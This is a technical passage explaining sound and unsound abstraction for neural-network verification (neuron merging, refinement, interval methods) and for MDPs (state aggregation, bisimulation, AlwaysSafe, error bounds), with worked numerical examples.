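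The rule merges two neurons of the same kind in the same layer. If they raise the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of their two incoming weights from each neuron in the previous layer, and the larger of their two constants. If they lower the output, it takes the smaller ones. In both cases, its outgoing weight to each neuron in the next layer is the sum of their two weights.

Merging neurons that raise the output is sound. ReLU outputs are never negative, so larger incoming weights give a larger sum, and the merged neuron's value is at least as high as that of either neuron it replaces. Giving it their combined outgoing weight has the same effect as raising both original neurons to that value, which can only raise the output. The network's inputs may be negative, but a modeller can shift each input range to start at zero and adjust the constants to compensate.

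Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(3x) = 7x.

Both neurons raise the output. Their incoming weights are 1 and 3, so the merged neuron gets the larger one, 3. Its outgoing weight is the sum of theirs, 1 + 2 = 3. The merged network computes 3·ReLU(3x) = 9x, which never exceeds 9. This proves that y ≤ 10 for the original network.

The same merged network is too coarse to prove y ≤ 8. The verifier reports a violation at x = 1, where the merged network outputs 9 but the original outputs only 7. This counterexample is spurious, so the merged neuron has to be split back into the original pair. The verifier can then prove y ≤ 8.

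Averaging the incoming weights can reduce the error, but it can also make the bound false. The average of 1 and 3 is 2, which gives 3·ReLU(2x) = 6x, and at x = 1 this is off by 1 instead of 2. But 6x lies below the true output, so a verifier would "prove" that y never exceeds 6.5, although y = 7 at x = 1. Weighting the average by the outgoing weights gives exactly 7x, but only because both neurons are active for every positive x. Because ReLU is convex, this weighted average never overestimates the sum when the outgoing weights are positive, and it underestimates the sum whenever one neuron is active while the other has a negative input. Averaging over the states of an environment carries a similar risk.

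### Choosing what to split

With more neurons, refinement can undo part of a merge. Elboher and colleagues illustrate this with

y = 5·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

Merging all three neurons gives 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂). At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the original network outputs 25 and the merged network outputs 48. If this input is a spurious counterexample, the tool scores each original neuron by multiplying how much the merge changed an incoming weight by how much it changed the neuron's value. The original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has value 4. The scores are 9, 0 and 4. The tool splits off the first neuron, which has the highest score, and the output drops from 48 to 33.

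Elboher and colleagues prove that splitting a merged neuron never raises the merged network's output and never takes it below the original's. The loop always ends if the underlying verifier does, because in the worst case it undoes every merge and restores the original network.

The order of merges matters when they affect neighbouring layers. Liu, Xing and colleagues give an example with two hidden layers of two neurons each, which computes 7x when x is not negative. Merging the first layer and then the second gives 8x, whereas the opposite order gives 10x. A tool that undoes merges in an arbitrary order may therefore produce a network that is no longer an over-approximation. Their tool, NARv, records the dependencies between merges and undoes a merge only when no remaining merge depends on it.

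### Other ways to replace neurons

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to taking the largest weight. The table applies them to the 7x network, whose true maximum is 7.

| Rule | Output after the change | Upper bound on y | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the largest incoming weight | 9x | 9 | yes |
| Fix the first neuron at its highest value | 1 + 6x | 7 | yes |
| Let each weight vary over an interval | anything from 2x to 12x | 12 | yes |
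| Move both neurons' ranges into the next layer's constant | anything from 0 to 7 | 7 | yes |
| Keep one neuron to represent both | 3x or 9x | 3 or 9 | no |
| Average the incoming weights | 6x | 6 | no |

NARv can either merge a neuron or replace it with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound if the neuron raises the output, and its lower bound otherwise. Both bounds come from interval analysis of the original network. NARv then folds the constant into the next layer and removes the neuron. In the example, ReLU(x) is at most 1, and replacing it with 1 proves y ≤ 8 with a single remaining neuron, where merging failed. At each step, NARv picks a neuron with a low estimated value and makes the change it estimates will lose the least accuracy.

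In 2019, Pavithra Prabhakar and Zahra Rahimi Afzal replaced weights with intervals. The merged neuron's incoming weight can be anything between the weights it replaces, here [1, 3]. The outgoing weights also form an interval, [1, 2], which the method multiplies by the number of merged neurons to get [2, 4]. The output is the set of all values that weights in these intervals can produce. It contains 7x, because the incoming weight can be 2 and the outgoing weight 3.5. The upper bound of 12 is looser than 9, but the method also gives a lower bound and doesn't require sorting the neurons.

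### Which activation functions allow it

The interval method was proved sound for ReLU. Sotoudeh and Thakur (*Abstract Neural Networks*, 2020) worked out when it is sound for other activation functions, the fixed functions that neurons apply to their weighted sums. They also allow weights to be represented by sets other than intervals, such as polyhedra, which can record how the weights depend on one another.

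Two conditions together are sufficient. The activation function σ must never be negative, and for any inputs a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ there must be some b between a₁ and aₙ with

σ(b) = (σ(a₁) + … + σ(aₙ))/n.

The second condition means that one merged neuron can take the average value of the neurons it replaces. Every continuous function satisfies this condition, and ReLU and the sigmoid satisfy both.

Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, fails the first condition. With a factor of 0.5 and x = 1, two neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1 have the values 1 and −0.5. If the network outputs each value separately, a single merged neuron with non-negative outgoing weights cannot produce both signs, so the abstract network's possible outputs do not include the true output. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 fails the second condition because it never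 takes the value 1/2.

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that such failures are unavoidable in general. If an activation function takes both positive and negative values or lacks the averaging property, then some network and some grouping of its neurons give an unsound result, as long as the weight sets are at least as precise as intervals. Both problems can be fixed. Adding a constant to the activations makes them non-negative on a bounded set of inputs, and the next layer can subtract the constant's effect. If the activation function has a jump, the abstract neuron can be allowed to take any value in the gap.

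The choice of weight set also matters. Suppose a modeller keeps only the endpoints of the intervals, 1 or 3 for the incoming weight and 2 or 4 for the outgoing weight. The merged network can then output only 2x, 4x, 6x or 12x, but the true output is 7x. Convex sets such as intervals avoid this problem because they include the values in between.

### Merging neurons that behave alike

Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, use k-means clustering, a standard way of grouping nearby points, to group neurons that take similar values on sample inputs. One neuron represents each group. It keeps its own incoming weights and takes over the outgoing weights of the whole group, so the error can be positive or negative.

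The method comes with a theorem that bounds its error. If e is the error in one layer's values, W is the matrix of weights to the next layer, and ε is the vector of distances between the next layer's neurons and their representatives, then the next layer's error is at most |We| + ε. The theorem covers only the sample inputs, because the distances were measured only on them. Suppose the only sample for the 7x network is x = 0. Both neurons output 0 there, so the measured distance and the error bound are both zero. But at x = 1, the merged network is off by 4 or by 2, depending on which neuron represents the pair.

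Ashok and colleagues also transfer robustness proofs to the original network. They run DeepPoly on the smaller network and widen its ranges by ε at each layer. According to their theorem, the widened ranges contain those DeepPoly would have found for the original. But in the example ε is zero and the widening changes nothing, so the theorem's claim needs distances that hold for every allowed input. Distances measured on samples don't guarantee that the neurons are similar on other inputs.

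The experiments used networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Wider networks seem to have more redundant neurons. In networks with six layers, the method removed 5.7% of the neurons when each layer had 50, 39.9% when each had 300, and 61.7% when each had 1,000, while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy.

Far fewer neurons could be merged if proofs had to transfer to the original network. For a network of that last shape, DeepPoly proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. After a 14.7% reduction, the whole procedure reported 195 images as robust in 36 minutes. At 18.1% it reported only 63, and at 19.4% none, although DeepPoly could still prove the smaller network robust on 196 images. Good accuracy after merging is therefore weak evidence that a proof will transfer. A developer can avoid the transfer by deploying the smaller network instead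 of the original, since the proof then applies to the network in use.

### Interval constants and checkable proofs

In 2023, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff proposed a rule, now part of the verification toolbox CORA, that merges neurons using proved ranges instead of measured similarity. CORA first uses interval propagation to bound every neuron's value over the whole input set. It then removes a group of neurons with similar ranges, multiplies their ranges by their outgoing weights, and adds the results to the next layer's constants, which become intervals. In the 7x example, the two neurons contribute [0, 1] + 2·[0, 3] = [0, 7].

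This is sound for the chosen input set, but the interval no longer depends on x. If the network also subtracted 6x, the true maximum would be 1, but the abstract network would give an upper bound of 7. The rule loses the least precision on neurons that hardly vary, such as sigmoid neurons whose output stays close to 1.

Even a sound method can give wrong answers if the program has a bug. Some verifiers therefore write a proof that a separate program can check, but existing verifiers of this kind do not support merged networks. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose to combine a proof that the abstract network meets the requirement with a proof that its outputs include the original network's. Marabou, a complete verifier, can already write the first proof if each interval constant is replaced by a pair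 of inequalities. A program checks the second proof layer by layer, confirming that the remaining weights match the original ones and that the intervals account for every removed neuron.

Proofs can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so merging should make them shorter. The paper presents a design but no implementation, and nobody knows yet how much shorter the proofs would be.

### When the smaller network saves time

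Merging saves time when a coarse network is enough to determine whether the property holds. But each spurious counterexample requires running the verifier again on a larger network.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz ran Marabou with and without merging on 90 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 20 hours each. Merging raised the number solved from 35 to 58. On problems that both versions solved, the median time fell from almost 18 hours to 17 minutes. Merging as far as possible, down to at most four neurons per hidden layer, was almost always faster than stopping earlier, because the first runs were quick.

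On 900 robustness problems, Marabou solved 805 with merging and 893 without it. On the problems that both versions solved, merging cut the median time from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds. The final networks had 104 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the originals.

Liu, Xing and colleagues tested the same tool on other ACAS Xu robustness problems with a one-hour limit. When it reached an answer, its networks averaged 684 to 887 hidden neurons, more than twice the original 300. Refinement had undone most of the merges, while the extra copies from the sorting step remained. At the largest radius, the tool solved 233 or 327 of 900 problems, depending on how it chose the first abstraction. NARv solved 886, and its networks averaged 229 hidden neurons.

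NARv's gains also depend on how hard the problem is. On an MNIST network with 512 hidden neurons, it was slower than plain Marabou at the smallest radius, averaging 100 seconds instead of 60. At the largest radius, it solved 20 of 25 problems within ten hours, while Marabou solved 7. These comparisons show what merging adds to an older verifier, but not whether NARv outperforms current tools, the best of which solve every ACAS Xu problem in the annual contest.

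Merging is especially useful when one task requires many similar proofs. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use it to explain image classifications. Each explanation is a set of pixels that, if they keep their values, guarantee the same class however the other pixels change within a given radius. To find a minimal set, the algorithm starts with all the pixels and tries to remove them one at a time, which takes at least one proof attempt per pixel.

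With CORA's merging rule, any set of pixels that suffices for the abstract network also suffices for the original. If the abstract network fails the test, the pixel has to stay in the explanation when the counterexample is real, while a spurious counterexample leads to refinement. The average time per image fell from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 on CIFAR-10 and from 23,504 to 10,235 on traffic signs. Anchors, a sampling-based method, took about half a second per MNIST image, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient.

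The MNIST results also show that explanations were larger when the abstract network was too small or too large. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, abstract networks that kept 10% of the neurons left an average of 507 of the 784 pixels in the explanation, because they were too coarse to remove more. The average fell to 286 when 50% of the neurons were kept, but rose to 373 at 90% because each proof took longer. Starting with a small network and refining it only when necessary gave the smallest explanations, with an average of 204 pixels, half the 409 left by the standard method on the full network.

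## When merging states preserves expected cost

Merging neurons gives bounds on a network's output for a single decision. An agent makes many decisions in a row, and their total cost also depends on how the environment responds. A modeller can bound that total by merging states of the environment and computing the expected cost in the smaller MDP. Under one condition, this equals the expected cost in the original MDP.

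### The exact condition

Suppose the abstraction map sends the states s₁ and s₂ to the same abstract state. The condition is that for every action a and every abstract state X,

cost(s₁, a) = cost(s₂, a) and P(X | s₁, a) = P(X | s₂, a).

Here P(X | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to one of the concrete states merged into X. The two states may lead to different concrete states, as long as they reach each group with the same probability. Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig adapted this idea to MDPs in 2003 under the name bisimulation, which computer scientists already used for other systems. Lihong Li and others later called it model irrelevance.

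Suppose the heated room's state also records the day of the week, while the cost depends only on the temperature and the action. If the room behaves the same every day, the modeller can merge the seven days. But if people open windows more often at weekends, a room at 19 °C is more likely to turn cold on a Saturday than on a Tuesday. The condition then fails, even though the day doesn't appear in the cost formula.

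The whole-degree bins from the heater example fail it too. At 19.2 °C the heater is on and the next reading is in bin 19, while at 19.4 °C it is off and the next reading is in bin 18. An over-approximation can include both transitions and stay sound, but no single probability for either one is correct at every temperature in the bin.

The proof that the condition preserves expected cost takes a few lines. Take a policy that chooses its actions from the abstract state alone. With no steps left, every state has a remaining cost of zero. Now assume that with n steps left, all the states merged into X have the same expected cost, Vₙ(X). With n + 1 steps left, taking action a in state s has the expected cost

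cost(s, a) + Σ P(X | s, a) Vₙ(X),

where the sum runs over all abstract states X. Every term is the same for s₁ and s₂, so their expected costs are equal. By induction this holds for any number of steps, and the abstract model computes the same number. If the policy picks actions at random, both states average over the same actions with the same probabilities.

Merging can still hide the worst case, because cost(s, a) may itself be an average. The condition allows a state that always costs 1 euro to merge with one that has a 1% chance of costing 100 euros and otherwise costs nothing. To preserve the worst case too, the modeller must require merged states to have the same possible costs.

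If all the costs and transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can find the coarsest merge that meets the condition. It first groups the states by cost, then keeps splitting any group whose members reach some group with different probabilities, until no group needs splitting.

### Keeping only the variables that influence cost

An agent's reward often depends on far more of the environment than its safety does. In *AlwaysSafe*, Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021) use this to keep an agent within a cost limit while it is still learning. The agent acts in a constrained MDP, where each step has a cost as well as a reward. It should earn as much reward as possible over a fixed number of steps while keeping its expected total cost within the limit. States can share an abstract state if they meet the exact condition for costs, even if their rewards differ. Simão and colleagues call such a merge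 cost-model-irrelevant.

One of their examples is a robot arm that can overheat. An abstract model used to limit the heat only has to record how often the motor ran in the last hour. The position of the object the arm should reach affects the reward but not the heat, so the model leaves it out.

If the state is a list of variables, a simple procedure finds a suitable merge. It starts with the variables in the cost formula and adds every variable that can affect the next value of any of them under some action. It repeats this with the added variables until there are no more to add, then drops the rest. In the heated room, the temperature is in the formula, open windows affect the temperature, and the day may affect the windows, so all three stay.

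This satisfies the condition because the next values of the kept variables depend only on the kept variables. It assumes that, given the current state and action, each variable changes independently of the others. If every variable eventually influences the cost, the procedure merges nothing, and if the cost depends only on the action, it merges all states into one. A valid merge with fewer abstract states than the procedure finds may also exist.

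### The six-state example

Simão and colleagues illustrate the method with an MDP that has three stages and an on/off switch, which makes six states. At the first stage, both actions lead to the second stage, with the switch off with probability p and on otherwise. At the second stage, a risky action costs 1 and a safe action costs 0, regardless of the switch. The risky action earns a reward of 1 if the switch is off, and the safe action earns 1 if it is on. The third stage is the end. The switch affects only rewards, so the abstract model drops it and has three states.

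Let c be the limit on expected cost. When the switch is on, the agent should take the safe action, which earns the reward without adding to the expected cost. When the switch is off, only the risky action earns any reward. Taking the risky action with probability q adds pq to the expected cost, so the best choice is q = c/p (or 1 if c is larger than p).

With p = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the agent takes the risky action one time in nine when the switch is off, and its expected reward is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A policy that ignores the switch must take the risky action with the same probability in both positions, at most 0.1. Its expected reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The abstract model gives the right cost for both policies, but the policy that uses only the abstract state earns less reward. AlwaysSafe therefore uses the abstract model to check costs and lets the policy depend on the full state.

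### The linear program

AlwaysSafe finds its policy with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The main unknowns are the probabilities that the agent is in a given state and takes a given action at a given step. The program maximises the expected reward, which is the sum of each probability times its reward. The probabilities must match the starting distribution, and the probability of entering a state must equal the probability of acting in it at the next step. The moves between states must also agree with the transition probabilities.

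A second set of unknowns represents the corresponding probabilities for the abstract states, each equal to the sum of the probabilities for the states merged into it. Together, these unknowns must follow the abstract model's transition probabilities and keep the expected cost within the limit.

In the six-state example, the solution gives probability 0.1 to "switch off, risky action", 0.8 to "switch off, safe action" and 0.1 to "switch on, safe action". In the abstract model, the risky action therefore has probability 0.1, which equals the limit. The switch is off with total probability 0.9, so when it is off, the policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1/0.9 = 1/9.

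AlwaysSafe assumes that a learning agent knows the abstract model but not the full transition probabilities or the rewards. For these unknowns, the program uses ranges around the agent's estimates and picks the most favourable values in them, which encourages the agent to explore. This optimism can make a full-state policy unsafe. If the agent estimates p as 0.9 give or take 0.1, the program uses p = 0.8, and the resulting policy takes the risky action with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. If p is really 0.9, the expected cost is 0.1125, which is above the limit.

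The program's abstract unknowns also define a policy that uses only the abstract state. Simão and colleagues prove that this policy's true expected cost never exceeds the limit, however uncertain the agent is about the rest of the environment. This follows from the exact condition, under which the policy has the same expected cost in the abstract model and in the environment.

To earn more reward, the agent eventually has to switch to the full-state policy. AlwaysSafe computes the highest expected cost this policy could have for any transition probabilities in the current ranges. If that cost is within the limit, the agent uses the full-state policy; otherwise it uses the abstract one. The best policy's expected cost is usually right at the limit, so even slight uncertainty makes it fail this test. A second version therefore lowers the limit in the program until the full-state policy passes,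 and uses the abstract policy if the program has no solution. For both versions, if the ranges contain the true probabilities with probability 1 − δ, then with at least that probability no policy the agent uses during training has an expected cost above the original limit.

### Experiments and assumptions

Simão and colleagues tested the method on three small problems, with 100 runs each. In the three-state problem, where costs depend only on the action, a standard optimistic learner without an abstract model exceeded the cost limit, while every version of AlwaysSafe stayed within it. In the six-state problem, the optimistic full-state policy was unsafe without the test. Only the version that lowers the limit step by step reached the best reward safely. The plain test never accepted the full-state policy, and a version with the limit fixed at 90% switched to that policy after about 500 episodes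 but remained below the best reward.

The third problem was a walk along a cliff on a 4 × 6 grid, where cells near the edge had a cost. Both coordinates affected the cost, so the abstract model had as many states as the original. The standard learner exceeded the cost limit for hundreds of episodes. AlwaysSafe did not, and it also lost less reward while learning, because the limit kept it away from the cliff.

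The limit on expected cost is 2, and the best policy takes one of two paths with equal probability. One path costs nothing and the other costs 4, so half of the runs cost twice the limit.

Simão and colleagues report in their supplement that their experiments used narrower ranges than the theory requires, and that these ranges do not depend on δ. The results therefore don't test the 1 − δ guarantee. The guarantee for the abstract policy doesn't use the ranges, so it is unaffected.

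The theorem requires a correct abstract model before learning starts. Simão and colleagues consider this reasonable because nobody should deploy a learning agent without understanding its safety risks. The requirement is plausible for an overheating motor, whose physics engineers know well, but less so for an environment full of people. If an engineer overlooks the effect of weekends on open windows, the abstract model is wrong and the theorem doesn't apply. Simão and colleagues left approximate abstract models to future work.

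### When the condition holds only approximately

The exact condition is brittle because a tiny change in one probability can make two equivalent states no longer equivalent, as Taylor, Precup and Panangaden point out in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*. Probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly, so a modeller needs to know how much small differences affect the expected cost.

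Suppose costs lie between 0 and C, and a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by gᵗ, where the discount g is less than 1. The total then cannot exceed C/(1 − g). Let e be the largest difference between a concrete state's cost and the cost in its abstract state. Let d be the largest transition error in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

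Write D for the largest error in the abstract model's prediction of total cost. The prediction for one state can go wrong in three places. The immediate cost is off by at most e. The predicted costs of the next states are off by at most D, and the discount reduces this to gD. Finally, the model may give the next abstract states the wrong probabilities. This misplaces at most d of the probability, and each misplaced unit changes the future cost by at most C/(1 − g). Together,

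D ≤ e + gD + g·d·C/(1 − g).

Solving for D gives

D ≤ (e + g·d·C/(1 − g)) / (1 − g).

The same bound holds for the highest expected cost that any policy can reach, including policies that use the full state. The same argument works with a maximum over actions, because if no action's expected cost changes by more than some amount, neither does the maximum.

If C = 1 and g = 0.99, the total cost can be at most 100. With e = 0.001 and d = 0.001, the error is at most 10, of which the cost error contributes 0.1 and the transition error 9.9. If d rises to 0.01, the bound is 99.1, so an abstract model can get every transition right to within one percentage point and still give almost no guarantee.

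Part of this comes from the formula itself. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, note that it adds a fresh transition error at every step, even after the predicted and real runs have already separated. The errors can then add up to more than the whole probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. After t steps, at least (1 − d)ᵗ of the probability is still in the same place. For costs between 0 and 1, this gives

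D ≤ 1/(1 − g) − (1 − e)/(1 − g(1 − d)).

The bound falls from 10 to 9.1 in the first case above and from 99.1 to 49.8 in the second. A discount of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance of stopping at each step. If the model also has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it goes wrong before the run stops about half the time.

Lobel and Parr prove their bound for two MDPs with the same states, but it also holds when the abstract model merges states. One can build an MDP on the concrete states that has the abstract model's costs and its probabilities of reaching each group. Within each group, this MDP divides the probability among the states as the real system does. The abstract model is then an exact merge of this MDP.

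No bound that uses only e, d and g can be tighter. In Lobel and Parr's example, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step in one MDP. In the other, it gives a reward of 1 − e and, at each step, moves with probability d to a state that gives no reward. The difference between the total rewards equals the bound.

A developer can still enforce a limit on the true cost by lowering the limit in the abstract model by D. For a policy that uses only the abstract state, a limit of 60 would become 10.2 when d is 0.01. Reducing d takes a lot of data, because estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.001 requires about 250,000 samples, and the model needs such estimates for every state and action.

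### Choosing actions with a merged model

An agent may also use a merged model to choose its actions. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in an approximate model is worse than the true best policy by at most twice the prediction error. This bound is 18.2 for d = 0.001 and 99.6 for d = 0.01.

Other work judges a merge by long-run costs instead of one-step errors. Every state has a lowest achievable expected cost. Let m be half the largest difference in this cost between two states in the same group, which is the smallest error possible when one number represents the whole group. *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) and *RAAM* (Petrik and Subramanian) bound how much worse the resulting policy can be than an optimal one.

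| Weights of the states inside a group | Extra cost at most | For g = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed beforehand, for example equal | 4gm/(1 − g)² | 39,600m |
| How often the policy visits each state | 2gm/(1 − g), averaged over visited states | 198m |
| The worst weights for each group and action | 2m/(1 − g), compared with the best policy that treats merged states alike | 200m |

With fixed weights, even m = 0.001 allows a loss of 39.6 out of 100. Van Roy proves this bound is sharp with an example in which a system can stay in one state at no cost. The planner merges this state with many others that lead to it after a one-time cost of 2m. In the merged model, that cost seems to recur at every step, so the group appears to cost up to 200m. A second group offers one-time gains of 2m, which also seem to recur, so it appears to be worth 200m. An agent in the second group will therefore incur a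 cost of almost 396m at every step to stay there, even though moving to the cost-free state would cost nothing.

Weighting the states by how often the policy visits them removes this mistake, because the system spends nearly all its time in the resting states rather than in those with fees or gains. But the policy and the weights depend on each other, so a consistent solution may not exist, and Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find one.

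Petrik and Subramanian avoid the circularity by assuming the worst weights within each merged state. Policies that the merged model describes badly then have a high predicted cost, so the planner is less likely to choose them. The predicted cost is also an upper bound on the true cost. Their result doesn't count the loss from forcing merged states to share actions, and the method cannot reduce that loss. In the six-state example, it is the difference between 0.2 and 0.18.

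Guan, Maity and Tsiotras include this loss in their bound in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026). They prove that the merged model's estimate of the best achievable reward is off by at most (2m + δ)/(1 − g), where δ here is the one-step gain if each merged state could choose its own action. Their algorithm learns a policy and a merge together. It starts with large square regions of a map, splits a region into four when different parts seem to need different actions, and merges the parts again when the split doesn't help enough.

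In a maze with 1,024 positions, the algorithm ended with 232 merged states. In a maze with 256 positions, it ended with 34 or 55 states, depending on the penalty for each extra state. With 34 states, its policy ignored two narrow corridors and took a longer route. In grid-navigation tests, the agent reached the goal less than 60% of the time when merging kept fewer than 20% of the states. The algorithm uses learned estimates to decide where to split states, because computing the bound would require the full model that merging is meant to avoid. The final policy therefore has no proved limit on its loss.

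### Measuring how similar two states are

Total variation treats all wrong transitions as equally bad. Suppose two states cost the same, but one leads to a state that costs 0.50 at every step and the other to a state that costs 0.51. If these next states are in different groups, the total variation is 1 and the error formula allows a difference of about 99, while the true difference is 0.99.

Bisimulation metrics, which Norm Ferns and others introduced in 2004, take this into account. Taylor and colleagues define the distance between two states s and u as the largest value, over all actions, of

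c₁·|R(s, a) − R(u, a)| + c₂·K(P(s, a), P(u, a)).

R is the reward or cost, and c₁ and c₂ are positive weights that add to at most 1. K is the Kantorovich, or Wasserstein, distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Moving probability between two states takes effort proportional to the distance between them.

The definition is circular because K depends on the distances being defined. The algorithm therefore starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge. The final distance between two states is zero exactly when they meet the bisimulation condition. If c₂ is at least g, the best achievable values of two states differ by at most their distance divided by c₁.

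With c₁ = 0.01 and c₂ = 0.99, the states in the example that cost 0.50 and 0.51 are 0.01 apart, so their total costs differ by at most 1. This bound is exact, since the totals are 50 and 51. The two states that lead to them are 0.0099 apart, which gives a bound of 0.99, equal to the true difference.

The metric also helps decide which states to merge. If every state in a group lies within ε of a chosen representative, the merged model's best value is off by at most 2ε/(c₁(1 − g)). But computing the distances requires repeatedly solving a transport problem for every pair of states and every action, so the method is slow for large systems.

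Ordinary bisimulation also misses symmetries, because it compares only actions with the same name. Taylor and colleagues allow different actions to match, so going south in one corridor can match going north in the opposite one. On a cross-shaped map with 25 positions and a reward in the centre, no two positions are bisimilar in the ordinary sense, but their version reduced the map to six or seven groups, roughly one for each distance from the centre.

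### Learned models with guarantees

Neither explicit grouping nor pairwise distances are practical when each state is an image. An agent can instead learn a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers, and a small model that predicts what happens to those numbers next. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, train such a model to minimise its errors in predicting the reward and the next list of numbers. They prove that the predicted value of a policy is off by at most

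(L_R + g·K_V·L_P)/(1 − g).

L_R is the largest reward error over all states and actions, and L_P is the largest transition error in Wasserstein distance. K_V limits how fast the predicted value changes from one list of numbers to another. The formula has the same form as the one for merged states, with K_V·L_P in place of d·C/(1 − g). If both errors are zero, states with different values under such a policy cannot have the same list of numbers. To keep K_V finite, Gelada and colleagues assume that nearby states do not drift apart too quickly, and they call this assumption relatively strong.

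An agent that has seen only some states cannot measure the largest errors over all of them. Gelada and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that uses average errors over the states a policy visits. Training can reduce these averages, but the bound limits only the average prediction error, so the prediction for a state the policy rarely visits can be badly wrong.

Florent Delgrange, Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez extended this work in 2022 to learned models with finitely many abstract states, which standard tools for MDPs can check. Their bounds also cover the probability of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. The agent can estimate the errors from samples, so the guarantees hold only with high probability.

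The difference between average and largest errors also matters for planning. In *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024) learn abstract models for agents that plan with whole skills, such as "walk north". For a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the learned model kept mainly the position and orientation and ignored the joints. Their bound on the prediction error requires a limit on the model's error in every state, but training minimises an average over collected data, so good training results alone don't show that this requirement is met.

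In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) use average errors because they allow much smaller models. In their example, an agent walks along a line to a goal, and the abstract model has only two states, "at the goal" and "elsewhere". Suppose the walk takes 100 steps. The model gives a 1% chance of arriving at each step, but the true chance is 100% from the last position before the goal. The largest transition error is therefore 0.99, while the average over the walk is only about 0.02.

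Their bound limits the average loss for a given distribution of starting states, and it requires the errors to be small under both the best policy and the policy the agent learns. That suits an agent that has to perform well on typical tasks. If the end of the line were a failure instead of a goal, the model's error would be largest in the one position where a safety bound has to be correct.

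## How merging states that differ makes a bound wrong

A machine has two working states, s and t. At each step, it fails with probability 0.9 from s and 0.1 from t; otherwise, it moves to the other working state. An engineer wants an upper bound on the probability that the machine fails within two steps.

From s, the system fails at the first step with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 it survives and moves to t, where it fails with probability 0.1, so its probability of failing within two steps is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. Starting from t, the probability is also 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91.

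Now suppose the engineer merges s and t into one abstract state. That state needs its own failure probability, and the bound depends on how the engineer chooses it.

| Abstract model | Failure probability per step | Within two steps | As an upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of s and t | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 | false |
| Worst of s and t at every step | 0.9 | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | sound but loose |
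| s and t kept apart | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.91 | exact |

The average gives a false bound, and the error grows with time. Over ten steps, the averaged model overstates the machine's chance of survival by a factor of about 165. The worst-case model is sound because no step has a risk above 0.9, but it is loose because it puts the machine in s twice in a row, which cannot happen. Splitting the abstract state back into s and t gives the exact answer.

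### Averages bound nothing

The states s and t break the exact condition from the previous section because they lead to failure with different probabilities. Averaging loses this difference, much as it did with the weights of two neurons, and the result can be too low or too high. If survivors stayed in the same state instead of switching, the probability of failing within two steps would be 0.99 from s and 0.19 from t. The averaged model would still give 0.75, which is too low for s and too high for t.

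In *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes*, Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues use the same two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, to explain the problem in planning. One of their examples shows that a single unusual state can make the result for a large merged group wrong, even in a system without chance. Adapted to failures, the example is a corridor of 1,000 positions. From 999 of them, the machine moves along step by step and fails at the end. The remaining position leads straight to safety, but no other position leads to it. Merging all 1,000 and averaging gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching safety at each step and the same chance of failing. The averaged model therefore puts the probability of failure at one half, although failure is certain from 999 of the positions.

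Unequal weights don't solve the problem. A merged model estimated from data weights each concrete state by how often it occurs in the data, as Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) explain in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. If three quarters of the machine's data came from s, the estimated risk per step would be 0.7. Starting from s, this happens to give the correct risk over two steps, 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, but it gives 0.7 instead of 0.9 for one step and 0.973 instead of 0.991 for three.

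Enough splitting of merged states removes the error, but a single split can make a bound worse. Tagorti and colleagues prove this for averages and for sound models that keep a range for each transition probability. In their example, three states each pay a reward of 1 per step and leave the group with probability 0.3, so each is worth 1/0.3, or 3.33. With all three merged, the ranges give exactly this value. After one state is split off, the model has a separate range for each destination and no longer records that the chance of leaving is always 0.3. For the remaining pair, it allows any chance of leaving from 0.25 to 0.35, and the bounds on their value widen to 2.89 and 3.89. These bounds are still sound, and in deterministic systems a split never loosens the bounds.

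### The merged process depends on its past

An average can be right for the first step and wrong for the next. Suppose the machine starts in s or t with equal probability, so the average, 0.5, is the correct risk at the first step. Nine out of ten survivors started in t, and they are now in s. The risk at the second step is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Those who survive both steps are again evenly divided between s and t, so the risk keeps alternating between 0.5 and 0.82, and no single probability is correct for every step.

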